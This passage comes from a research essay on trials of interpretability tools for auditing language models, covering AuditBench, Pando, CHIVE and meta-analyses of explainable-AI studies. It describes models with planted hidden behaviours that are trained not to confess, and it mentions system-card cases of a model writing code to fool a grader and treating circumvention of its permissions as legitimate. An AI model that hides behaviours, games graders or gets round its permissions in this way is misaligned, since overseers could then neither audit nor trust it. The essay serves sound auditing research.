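A trial with only the first and last arms would show an uplift of 42 points, which readers might credit to the tools. All four arms together show that the tools add 30 points for auditors who can't see the training data and only two for those who can. An outside inspector without the data should want the tools, while the company that trained the model might do better to search its own records.

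A placebo arm could use the same interface but show features from an unrelated model. But this would waste skilled people's time, so researchers might test it in a smaller trial first.

The trial should include some models without a planted flaw. Otherwise it would not penalise an auditor who always reports something suspicious, and a tool that produces many false alarms could look effective. Given what Szablewski and colleagues found, researchers should also plant each flaw by several training methods and check whether the uplift is similar across methods.

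Auditors would describe the flaw in their own words, and blinded graders would compare their reports with the flaw that was planted. The pre-registered plan would have to define success precisely. For example, an auditor might notice that a model flatters its users without discovering that it does so to score highly with a reward model. Counting that as a success would favour methods that reveal behaviour, and requiring auditors to find the cause would favour methods that examine the model's internals.

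Even a large improvement would take many audits to detect. If tools raised the success rate from 30% to 60%, a trial would need about 40 audits in each arm, or 160 across the four arms, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Having each auditor investigate several models, with and without the tools, would reduce the number of people needed, but the effects of earlier audits would carry over to later ones.

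## AI agents standing in for human users

A trial that would need 160 audits by skilled people becomes affordable if AI agents do the auditing instead. Researchers still compare work done with and without the tool. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by prompting another model, calling tools and choosing what to try next.

An agent can also attempt the same case many times with the tool and many times without it, because it starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. People remember the cases they have already judged, which limits every human trial. Sheshadri and colleagues point out, for example, that people can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. The drawback of using agents is that the trial measures the agent's uplift, and people might gain more or less from the same tool.

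### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for agents to audit. All are versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour through either documents or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

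The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In the basic arm it could only chat with the target, and in each of the other twelve it could also use one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. Each arm had 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per arm and 11,648 in all.

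The three most successful tools only query the model, without examining its internals. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. User sampling has the model write the user's side of a conversation. None of these helped when the agent had to operate them itself, but they outperformed all the other tools when a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results at once.

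| What the agent had besides chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a second model's prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
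| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Five of the tools read or altered the target's activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of them, the honesty tool, lowered the rate, and the other four averaged about 51%, calculated from the reported figures. But on models with the more effective training against confession, the five tools lowered success by almost four percentage points on average.

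The gains could be large for a particular behaviour, such as one model's habit of criticising AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. In the versions of this model that were easiest to audit, the agent discovered the habit in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling and a second model's prompts, so finding the habit did not require looking inside the model.

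The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that its tools produced, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When a sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in a model that faked its test results, the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. The honesty tool often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted effort following up these admissions.

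The results are less precise than the large number of runs suggests. The margin of error on an arm's success rate would be about three percentage points if its 896 runs were independent, but they aren't. The 16 runs on each model are like 16 answers from one participant, and the 56 models share only 14 behaviours. More runs would not help researchers much in predicting how a tool would do on a new behaviour. The scoring was also generous, since every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

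The comparison between kinds of tool was also somewhat uneven. The sparse autoencoder tool showed the agent activations from 50 generic prompts, but when a second model wrote the prompts, the agent could give it a hint about what to write. Generic prompts are unlikely to reveal odd behaviour that appears only when the user claims to work at Anthropic. No tool that used activations helped the agent find that behaviour, but user sampling with the second model's prompts did in nearly every run on two of the four versions.

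### Hidden rules with true and false explanations

An agent can sometimes learn what a model is doing by asking it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this by varying what the model would say. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten facts. In one example, the model calls a request a policy violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They trained a third of the models to give the true rule as their reason, and another third to give a false rule based on entirely different facts. They did not train the rest to give reasons.

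The agent saw ten cases with the model's answers and, in most arms, one other kind of information about those cases. GPT-5.1 wrote the likely rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new cases to predict the model's answers.

| Correct predictions, by what the model learned to give as its reason | Nothing | True rule | False rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With the model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
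| With gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| With the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Simple program, ten cases only | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Gradient attribution and relevance patching are feature-attribution methods. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words, as if the model had stopped computing early, and circuit tracing follows the path from input to output through the model's features. Asking the model worked best when it gave its true rule. When it gave no reason or a false one, the two attribution methods raised accuracy by about three to five points, and the other tools hardly changed it. Those other tools gave the agent more to read, so the gain from attribution probably came from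 the content of its output rather than its length.

Zhong and colleagues then examined what each tool's scores depended on. With relevance patching, more than half the variation in scores came from whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. With the logit lens, nearly half came from which fact it was, and about 2% from whether it was part of the rule. A tool can therefore detect that a model represents a car's price without showing whether the price affected its answer.

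They also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Write D for the ten cases, V for the model's stated reason, W for the tool's output, X for a new case and Y for the model's answer to it. For an ideal predictor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has everything else. If I is zero, the ideal predictor gains nothing, much like the ideal reasoner in Guo and colleagues' proof.

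Real agents are not ideal, which makes their uplift harder to interpret. The program in the last row of the table used no language model and no tool. It took a majority vote among rules of the right form that fitted the ten cases, and it predicted better than the agent did from the same cases without a tool. On models trained to give no reason, the agent with relevance patching scored 4.7 points higher than the agent without a tool, but only 2.6 points higher than the program. On models that gave a false rule, it scored 0.2 points higher than the program. The form of the rules was built into the program, which gave it an advantage, but its success suggests that some of the uplift came from making up for evidence the agent had overlooked.

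The study also shows that such a trial is cheap to repeat. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on their methods. It tested 78 variants for around $600, and the best one predicted the models' answers one or two points more accurately than relevance patching.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* moves from planted behaviours to natural ones, using an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

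1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

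In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently treated "max" as the upper limit because of its name.

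The researchers turned such experiments into claims for another agent to judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points (it was 83 in the example) and false if it was at most 15, and they discarded the rest. With only 30 answers before and after an edit, chance can easily move the measured rate by ten points, so the gap between the two cutoffs keeps most of that noise out of the labels. The false claims are still plausible, because each came from an edit that the investigating agent had thought worth trying.

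The predicting agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In the tool arms, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free-form text, and the agent could request descriptions for up to 32 words or word pieces per call. The sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each chosen place, with a short label for each. The agent could not edit the prompt or alter the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

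The results below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. As in the anaesthetists' trial, guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| AUC | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

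No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini significantly worse. The researchers tried to overturn this result by changing the number of tool calls and the amount of text per call, and by repeating the test on a second target model. They also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. None of these attempts produced any uplift.

The tools changed the agent's answers. Opus gave a different verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones when it had the natural-language autoencoder, mostly because it more often said that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

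In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The agent concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would not matter, but changing it stopped the behaviour. Without the autoencoder, the agent had leaned toward the right answer.

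The tools usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see these in the conversation. It needed to know the link between them. A language model checked the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of the claims (0.6%). This resembles the problem in Pando, where most tools showed what the model was representing but not what affected its decision.

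Perhaps no tool could have helped, since the researchers say they don't know how predictable these claims are for anyone who can't run the experiment. They separately trained two models on tens of thousands of such claims about their own behaviour, and both scored within 0.03 AUC of Opus, which had no such training. This may mean there is little room to improve on the baseline, although it could also reflect the limits of that training.

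Each investigation cost one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model, and a full evaluation set cost about $3,300. The labels come from the target model's measured behaviour, so building the set requires no human experts.

### Earlier gains, and what to make of system cards

The same kinds of tools had helped agents find planted behaviours in fine-tuned models. Because narrow training leaves traces, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. Researchers have used this method to find a word that a model was trained to keep secret. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the conversation, as with the names "max" and "min", so there is no unrelated concept to notice.

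Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its tests of new models. All four researchers in the CHIVE study helped develop activation oracles, so they had no reason to hope for a null result. In a blog post, also called *Would this change your answer?*, they argue that the result neither validates nor invalidates the use of such tools in system cards.

The test differs from system card investigations in ways that could reasonably matter, but the study provides no evidence that the tools do better in those investigations. The test requires behaviours whose causes an experiment can establish, whereas investigators working on system cards mostly use the tools when nobody can check the answer. The tested behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. System cards deal with behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader,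 which may have a clearer representation inside the model. Investigators may also follow up cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, and those could be more informative than average.

System cards also tend to describe what a model believed, for instance that it saw getting around its permissions as legitimate. The researchers point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it not believed this. That is a causal claim, and the tools did not help agents judge such claims. The researchers think people should treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and ideally test them by experiment. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have learned from the transcript alone. Readers need that comparison, which matches the arm of a trial without the tool, to tell how much the tool contributed.

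Another defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means. The researchers checked this against four published case studies of natural-language autoencoders, including one in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. The models' first three guesses included the cause found with the tool in at least 60% of attempts. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, and four cases are too few to show how often a tool produces an idea that nobody would have had without it.

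### Whether people would gain what agents gain

Before language models were good enough to stand in for users, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared simulated users with real ones. Each simulated user, or SimEval, was a machine-learning model trained on examples of what a participant would see, together with the right answers. The three tasks were to predict a model's output, to judge whether raising one feature would raise the output, and to notice that someone had filled gaps in the training data with an average value.

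The table gives accuracy with an explanation minus accuracy without one, calculated from the reported averages. Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule.

| Task and explanation | Uplift for simulated users | Uplift for people |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output: LIME | +11.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Predict the output: Anchors | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| Effect of raising a feature: LIME | +39.4 | +20.8 |
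| Effect of raising a feature: SHAP | +4.6 | −7.2 |
| Notice the bad data: SHAP | +32.7 | +26.7 |
| Notice the bad data: LIME | +8.6 | +7.3 |

Results for simulated users and people agree better than one might expect, given that the simulated users were far more accurate in every condition. Explanations that greatly helped simulated users also greatly helped people. Small gains for simulated users were a less reliable guide, since people did slightly worse with SHAP on the second task, though this could be chance. The last two tasks had only 20 people per arm, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on small differences between simulated users.

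A SimEval tests whether an explanation contains useful information, but it gets far more practice than people do. In this comparison it learned from up to 1,000 examples, while people in the last two tasks practised on 15. It is also poorly suited to detecting harm, because it can learn to ignore a misleading explanation and people often can't. AIhub describes an experiment on matching submitted papers to reviewers in which popular explanation methods made people more confident but significantly worse at the task. The researchers there recommend using simulated users to narrow down which explanations to test on people, but not to replace user studies.

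The simple models that Martin and colleagues trained on the fraud trial's data were also simulated users, so they can be compared with the real analysts. Neither benefited significantly from explanations, but two noisy experiments can easily agree on a null result. The match was weaker on individual payments, where the simulated users' output predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own risk score did (AUC of 0.68 to 0.73, against 0.70 to 0.73).

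Language models can be misled by an explanation, as Gemini was, but they may not make the same mistakes as people. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models take the place of participants in an earlier study. The participants had rated explanations of an app's predictions, made predictions themselves and said how confident they were. Some of the predictions were about whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and others were about whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe.

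The two best models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical findings. They did well on predictions and worst on confidence. Picking the best two of seven models after seeing the results inflates this figure, and the study may have been in the models' training data. The smaller of two Llama models resembled people more closely than the larger one, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in. The original study compared two kinds of explanation but had no group that worked without an explanation, so even a perfect match would not have shown that language models can predict uplift. All seven models are now old, and current ones might do better or worse.

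An agent may need a tool less than a person does. Opus can read a long conversation closely and has extensive knowledge of code, so a description of Gemma's activations may add little to what it has already worked out. A person who skims the same conversation might benefit from a tool that draws attention to the words "max" and "min". In that case, CHIVE's null result would understate how much the tool helps people.

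An agent may also use a tool less well than a person would. A human auditor who saw features about competitive programming might have asked the model to solve some programming problems, which Haiku mostly did not do. But an agent will read thousands of feature labels, while a person would probably stop after a few dozen. An agent's uplift can therefore be higher or lower than a person's, depending on the tool, and no single correction would convert one into the other.

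Thousands of runs with one agent are closer to thousands of answers from one person than to a trial with thousands of participants. CHIVE used three predicting models, and the natural-language autoencoder affected Gemini quite differently from the other two. If the study had tested only Gemini, it would have concluded that the tool does serious harm.

These objections don't apply if agents are the tool's intended users. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that capable agents could help audit new models before release. A trial with agents of a tool built for that purpose would test its real users. The trial would need to be repeated often, because more capable agents may use the tool better but may also find more without it.

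For tools meant for people, researchers could directly test whether agents can stand in for human users. They could give people a sample of CHIVE's claims, with and without the tool outputs that the agents saw, and compare each tool's uplift for people with its uplift for agents. If the tools ranked in a similar order for people and agents, researchers could use agents to choose which tools to test on people. CHIVE's tools may be a poor place to start, though, because the comparison requires tools that help people or agents.

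## What studies that pool many trials find

Individual trials of explanations have had mixed results. Heatmaps helped factory workers find faulty circuit boards, feature attributions slowed fraud analysts without improving their decisions, and seeing a model's formula made online workers worse at catching an absurd apartment price. A meta-analysis combines many trials into one average, which is more precise than a single result, and measures how much the trials differ. The newest on this question, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 33 studies from 27 articles ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). People who had an AI's advice and an explanation classified cases much better than people with no help, but hardly better than people who had only the advice.

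### Putting different results on one scale

Five points on a hard test may mean more than five points on an easy one, and some trials don't measure accuracy at all. Meta-analysts therefore divide each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' scores vary:

g = (average with the tool − average without it) / standard deviation

The result is called Hedges' g, and it includes a small correction for trials with few participants. By convention, researchers call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

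*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment on recognising dog breeds. People were right 68.1% of the time alone and 80.1% of the time when they had an AI's advice and saw how certain the AI was. That difference of 12 points is 0.83 standard deviations (g = 0.83). The meta-analysis calculates g for every comparison and averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

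A pooled g is easier to understand when converted back to percentage points. In many of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the standard deviation of accuracy was about ten percentage points, so a g of 0.5 in those experiments is a difference of about five points and a g of 0.1 is about one.

### No help, or advice without an explanation

Both meta-analyses compare people who have advice and an explanation with two different control groups.

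| Pooled g (95% interval) | Compared with no help | Compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, nine articles | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| 2026, 27 articles | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Only the last column shows what the explanation adds. Haag's estimate of 0.09 is statistically significant and comes from about 7,700 participants, compared with 999 in the 2022 analysis, but it amounts to roughly one extra correct answer in a hundred. The two analyses also share some trials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared none.

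The dog experiment shows how much an effect size can depend on the control group. It also had an arm with the AI's advice but no certainty display, and people in that arm were right 79.9% of the time. The display has a g of 0.83 compared with no help, but 0.02 compared with the advice alone.

Pooling the two comparisons could make a useless explanation look valuable. Suppose an AI's advice improves decisions by a g of 0.8 and an explanation adds nothing. Trials that compare the explained advice with no help will show an effect of 0.8, and trials that compare it with plain advice will show 0. Pooling five equally large trials of each kind gives an average of 0.4, which looks like a moderate benefit from explanations. With eight trials of the first kind and two of the second, the average rises to 0.64.

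Neither meta-analysis makes this mistake, and Schemmer and colleagues warn that their 0.59 may reflect the advice and not the explanations. Still, the 0.59 obscures one trial's finding. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve on an AI's answer shown with its confidence. Schemmer and colleagues counted the confidence display as an explanation, which left that trial without an advice-only arm, so it contributed nothing to the estimate of 0.07. But it supplied 14 of the 33 comparisons behind the 0.59, all favourable. Haag treats advice with a confidence score as advice alone, which is the better choice when the question is whether explanations are worth adding.

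Even the small gain in Haag's analysis may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, or the chance that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. Researchers commonly left out details of how they assigned people to groups, or excluded participants after assignment. In the studies with the lowest risk, the gain from adding explanations to advice was g = 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14). It was 0.11 in studies where Haag had some concerns and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in those with high risk. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer statistically significant.

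The ratings are also slightly generous. Haag counted a study as low-risk if its only problem was a lack of pre-registration, because pre-registration is rare in parts of the field.

### How much the trials differ

An average means less when a tool helps in some settings and harms in others. Researchers use the word heterogeneity for differences between trials that go beyond what chance would produce, and they often measure it with I²:

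I² = (Q − df) / Q

Q adds up the squared distances between each result and the pooled average, with more weight on precise results. The number df is one less than the number of comparisons, and it is roughly what Q would be if the differences were due only to chance. Haag pooled 68 comparisons between explained advice and plain advice. With a df of 67 and a Q of 133, I² was about 50%. For the comparison with no help, I² was 86%.

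A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie. It therefore shows how far apart the effects are, which I² doesn't, because I² is a proportion. Schemmer and colleagues' interval for explanations compared with advice alone runs from −0.59 to 0.74. It is based on only 11 comparisons, but it is consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a fairly large benefit, so a hospital choosing a tool can't assume that it will get the average effect.

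The effect can vary even when the research team and the method stay the same. Alufaisan and colleagues tested if-then rules on two tasks. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that adding the rules to the AI's advice had an effect size (g) of 0.28 for predicting income and −0.55 for predicting reoffending. Alufaisan and colleagues reported no significant effect on either task, but Schemmer and colleagues' interval for reoffending excludes zero. The standard deviations may explain part of the discrepancy, because many articles didn't state them and Schemmer and colleagues had to read them off published charts.

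Nobody has convincingly explained why the effects differ. Haag found a g of 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for explanations that show similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Removing the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons reduced I² from 50% to 15% and left the average almost unchanged, so a few unusual results account for most of the variation. Haag rightly takes this as a sign that the small average is stable, but a designer would learn more from those five comparisons than from the other 63, because they may include the conditions under which an explanation makes a real difference.

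Whether explanations help may depend on the AI's accuracy and the quality of the explanations. In Kayser and colleagues' X-ray trial, explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice and could do harm when it didn't. Haag could not test either factor, because most studies did not report the necessary measures or were too alike. An average effect near zero may therefore include both gains and losses.

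### People and AI compared with the better of the two

A larger meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

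The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), as happened to the anaesthetists who used Prescience. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

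Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and they suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's, because Haag compared randomised groups within the same trial. Vaccaro and colleagues compared effect sizes with and without explanations across studies whose tasks, participants and AI systems also differed. Results varied so much between studies (I² = 97.7%) that a small effect of explanations would be easy to miss.

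Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the trials gave people too little chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 articles behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found only ten with conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Without this feedback, people given explanations did clearly worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, they seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.3), but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. In studies without explanations, they found no evidence that feedback mattered.

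Feedback could plausibly help, and the fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' trial worked without it. But none of the 74 articles reports an experiment that randomly varied feedback, so something else about the studies that gave it may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' work probably confounds the comparison, since it accounts for three of the seven tasks that had both feedback and explanations. People and the AI were about equally accurate on its questions, and people working with the AI did better than either alone, even without explanations.

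The figure of −0.31 compares people who had explanations with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Because it doesn't compare them with people who had the AI's advice without explanations, it doesn't show that explanations made anyone's decisions worse.

### Trials that are missing from the averages

A meta-analysis can include only reported results. If small trials with disappointing results stay unpublished, the published small trials will show larger effects on average than the big ones. Egger's test is a check for this pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues found it in the comparison between people with an AI and people alone (p = 0.002), so the benefit of 0.64 may be inflated. They did not find it when they compared people with an AI to the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Haag found no sign of it in either comparison, but the estimate for explained advice against no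 help was too imprecise to rule out an asymmetry as large as the one Vaccaro and colleagues found.

Haag found 27 reports that qualified, but excluded 82 because they had no suitable control group. Haag excluded another eight because the standard deviation was unavailable, even after Haag wrote to the researchers.

Some exclusions also made the pool less like real work. Haag left out within-subject trials, where each person works under several conditions, to avoid carry-over between conditions. The rule is reasonable, but researchers often use that design because experts are scarce. The rule excludes the trials with three fraud analysts and Kayser and colleagues' trial with clinicians. Senoner and colleagues' experiments with factory workers and radiologists, which had some of the best results for heatmaps, are not in the pool either. All the experiments in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis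 took place online.

Haag also included only tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, which excludes tasks such as estimating apartment prices or people's ages. Accuracy was the only outcome, so the results don't account for reading time or how serious each mistake is.

The tasks were short as well. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effect sizes pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues came from laboratory or online settings, and that 332 came from experiments with a single session. Participants typically made about 30 decisions, so the averages are weak evidence about an analyst who uses the same tool every day for a year.

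The biggest gap in these analyses is tools that read the internals of large language models. Haag considered only feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, mostly for models that sort cases into categories. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023. Neither analysis can estimate how much a sparse autoencoder helps someone find a hidden objective in a language model. A new search would add little, because researchers have run almost no randomised trials of such tools with people.

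## Why such trials are hard to run at scale

One reason for this shortage of trials is the number of people that each one needs.

### The sample a trial needs

Suppose people judge 80% of cases correctly without a tool, and researchers want to know whether the tool raises this to 85%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If all decisions were independent, each arm would need

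n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 decisions

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary. Because the formula divides by the square of the improvement, detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. Suppose each person makes 50 decisions, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.05. That is a modest figure. It means that most people's long-run accuracy lies within about nine points of the average. The sample must then grow by a factor called the design effect:

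design effect = 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

Each arm now needs about 3,100 decisions, or 63 people. Giving each person more cases doesn't help much. With 200 cases each, an arm would still need 50 people, and even with unlimited cases it would need about 45, because the trial has to average over differences between people.

| Improvement to detect | People per arm, 5% threshold | People per arm, 0.5% threshold |
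|---|---|---|
| 80% to 85% | 63 | 106 |
| 80% to 81% | about 1,700 | about 2,900 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. The bottom row is more sobering because its effect, one extra correct answer in a hundred, is roughly the gain from adding explanations to advice in Haag's meta-analysis.

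All this covers only one tool, one task, one kind of user and one model. To compare five tools with a no-tool arm, researchers would need six arms of 63 people, or 378 in total. Repeating the comparison for every combination of three tasks, two kinds of user and two models would take 4,536 people, but the retailer in the fraud trials had only three analysts.

Researchers can't run one trial and assume its result holds everywhere, because uplift depends on what people already know, how often the model is wrong, and whether they can check what the tool shows them. Heatmaps helped factory workers who had a reference picture beside them, but that is weak evidence about whether they would help a clinician looking at an ambiguous shadow. Even testing whether a tool helps novices more than experts takes many more participants. Splitting a trial into two groups halves the data behind each group's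 uplift, and the difference between the two estimates carries the uncertainty of both. Detecting a difference as large as the uplift itself therefore takes about four times the sample, or roughly 500 people instead of 126.

The cheapest remedy is a within-subject design, in which each person works both with and without the tool. If everyone still makes 50 decisions, 25 in each condition, the trial needs about 35 people in total. It needs more if the tool helps some people much more than others. Another drawback is carry-over, where working in one condition affects how people perform in the other.

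### Lessons from trials of AI access

Statistics are only part of the difficulty. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), a project led from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials with language models. Nearly all the trials compared people with and without access to a language model on tasks in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and software engineering. Because they tested access to AI rather than to interpretability tools, only some of their problems apply to trials of those tools.

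The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of that size, with 55 people in each arm, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations, nearly six times Haag's estimate for explanations. Samples are small partly because specialists are expensive. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The fraud trials had the right users, but AIhub reports that scheduling was difficult because the analysts had to take time away from their ordinary work.

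Another problem is that the model can change during the study. An interviewee planning a cybersecurity trial found that a publicly available model refused requests far more often after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone with the model at the same time, the comparison between arms may still be fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. Interpretability tools make this problem worse because researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one particular model, and the autoencoder's features may no longer fit after an update.

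The remedy is to freeze the model for the length of the trial. Paskov and colleagues point out that freezing a commercial model requires the developer's cooperation. Researchers don't need that cooperation if they download an open-weight model. Either way, they may end up with a precise result about a model that people have stopped using. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks language models on an index that combines many measures of capability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change three or four times during a trial that takes six months from recruitment to publication.

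A model may stay in use for years after it loses the lead, as a bank's fraud model might. But researchers need a new group of participants to repeat a trial with a new model, whereas they can rerun a benchmark whenever they like. One interviewee complained about reviewers who ask why a study didn't also try some other model, as if that were easy.

Control groups that secretly use AI are a serious problem for trials of AI access, but a smaller one for trials of interpretability tools, which are easier to withhold. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to cheating, so that researchers can exclude their data. Excluding people after assignment can bias the results, because those who cheat, or who admit it, may differ from the rest. Paying participants for good work makes them try as hard as they would in a real job, but it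 also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Participants' expectations can affect the results in almost the same way as in other trials. Participants can see whether they have the tool, and those who believe in it may try harder or trust the model more. A placebo explanation can control for much of this effect, but it requires another arm, which means another 63 people in the example above.

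### Participants who misread the tools

Interviewees also worried about uneven skill with AI. One said that complete novices may show little uplift because they don't know how to use a language model, and might do much better after six months of practice. The problem is worse for interpretability tools, which even people who build models for a living often misuse.

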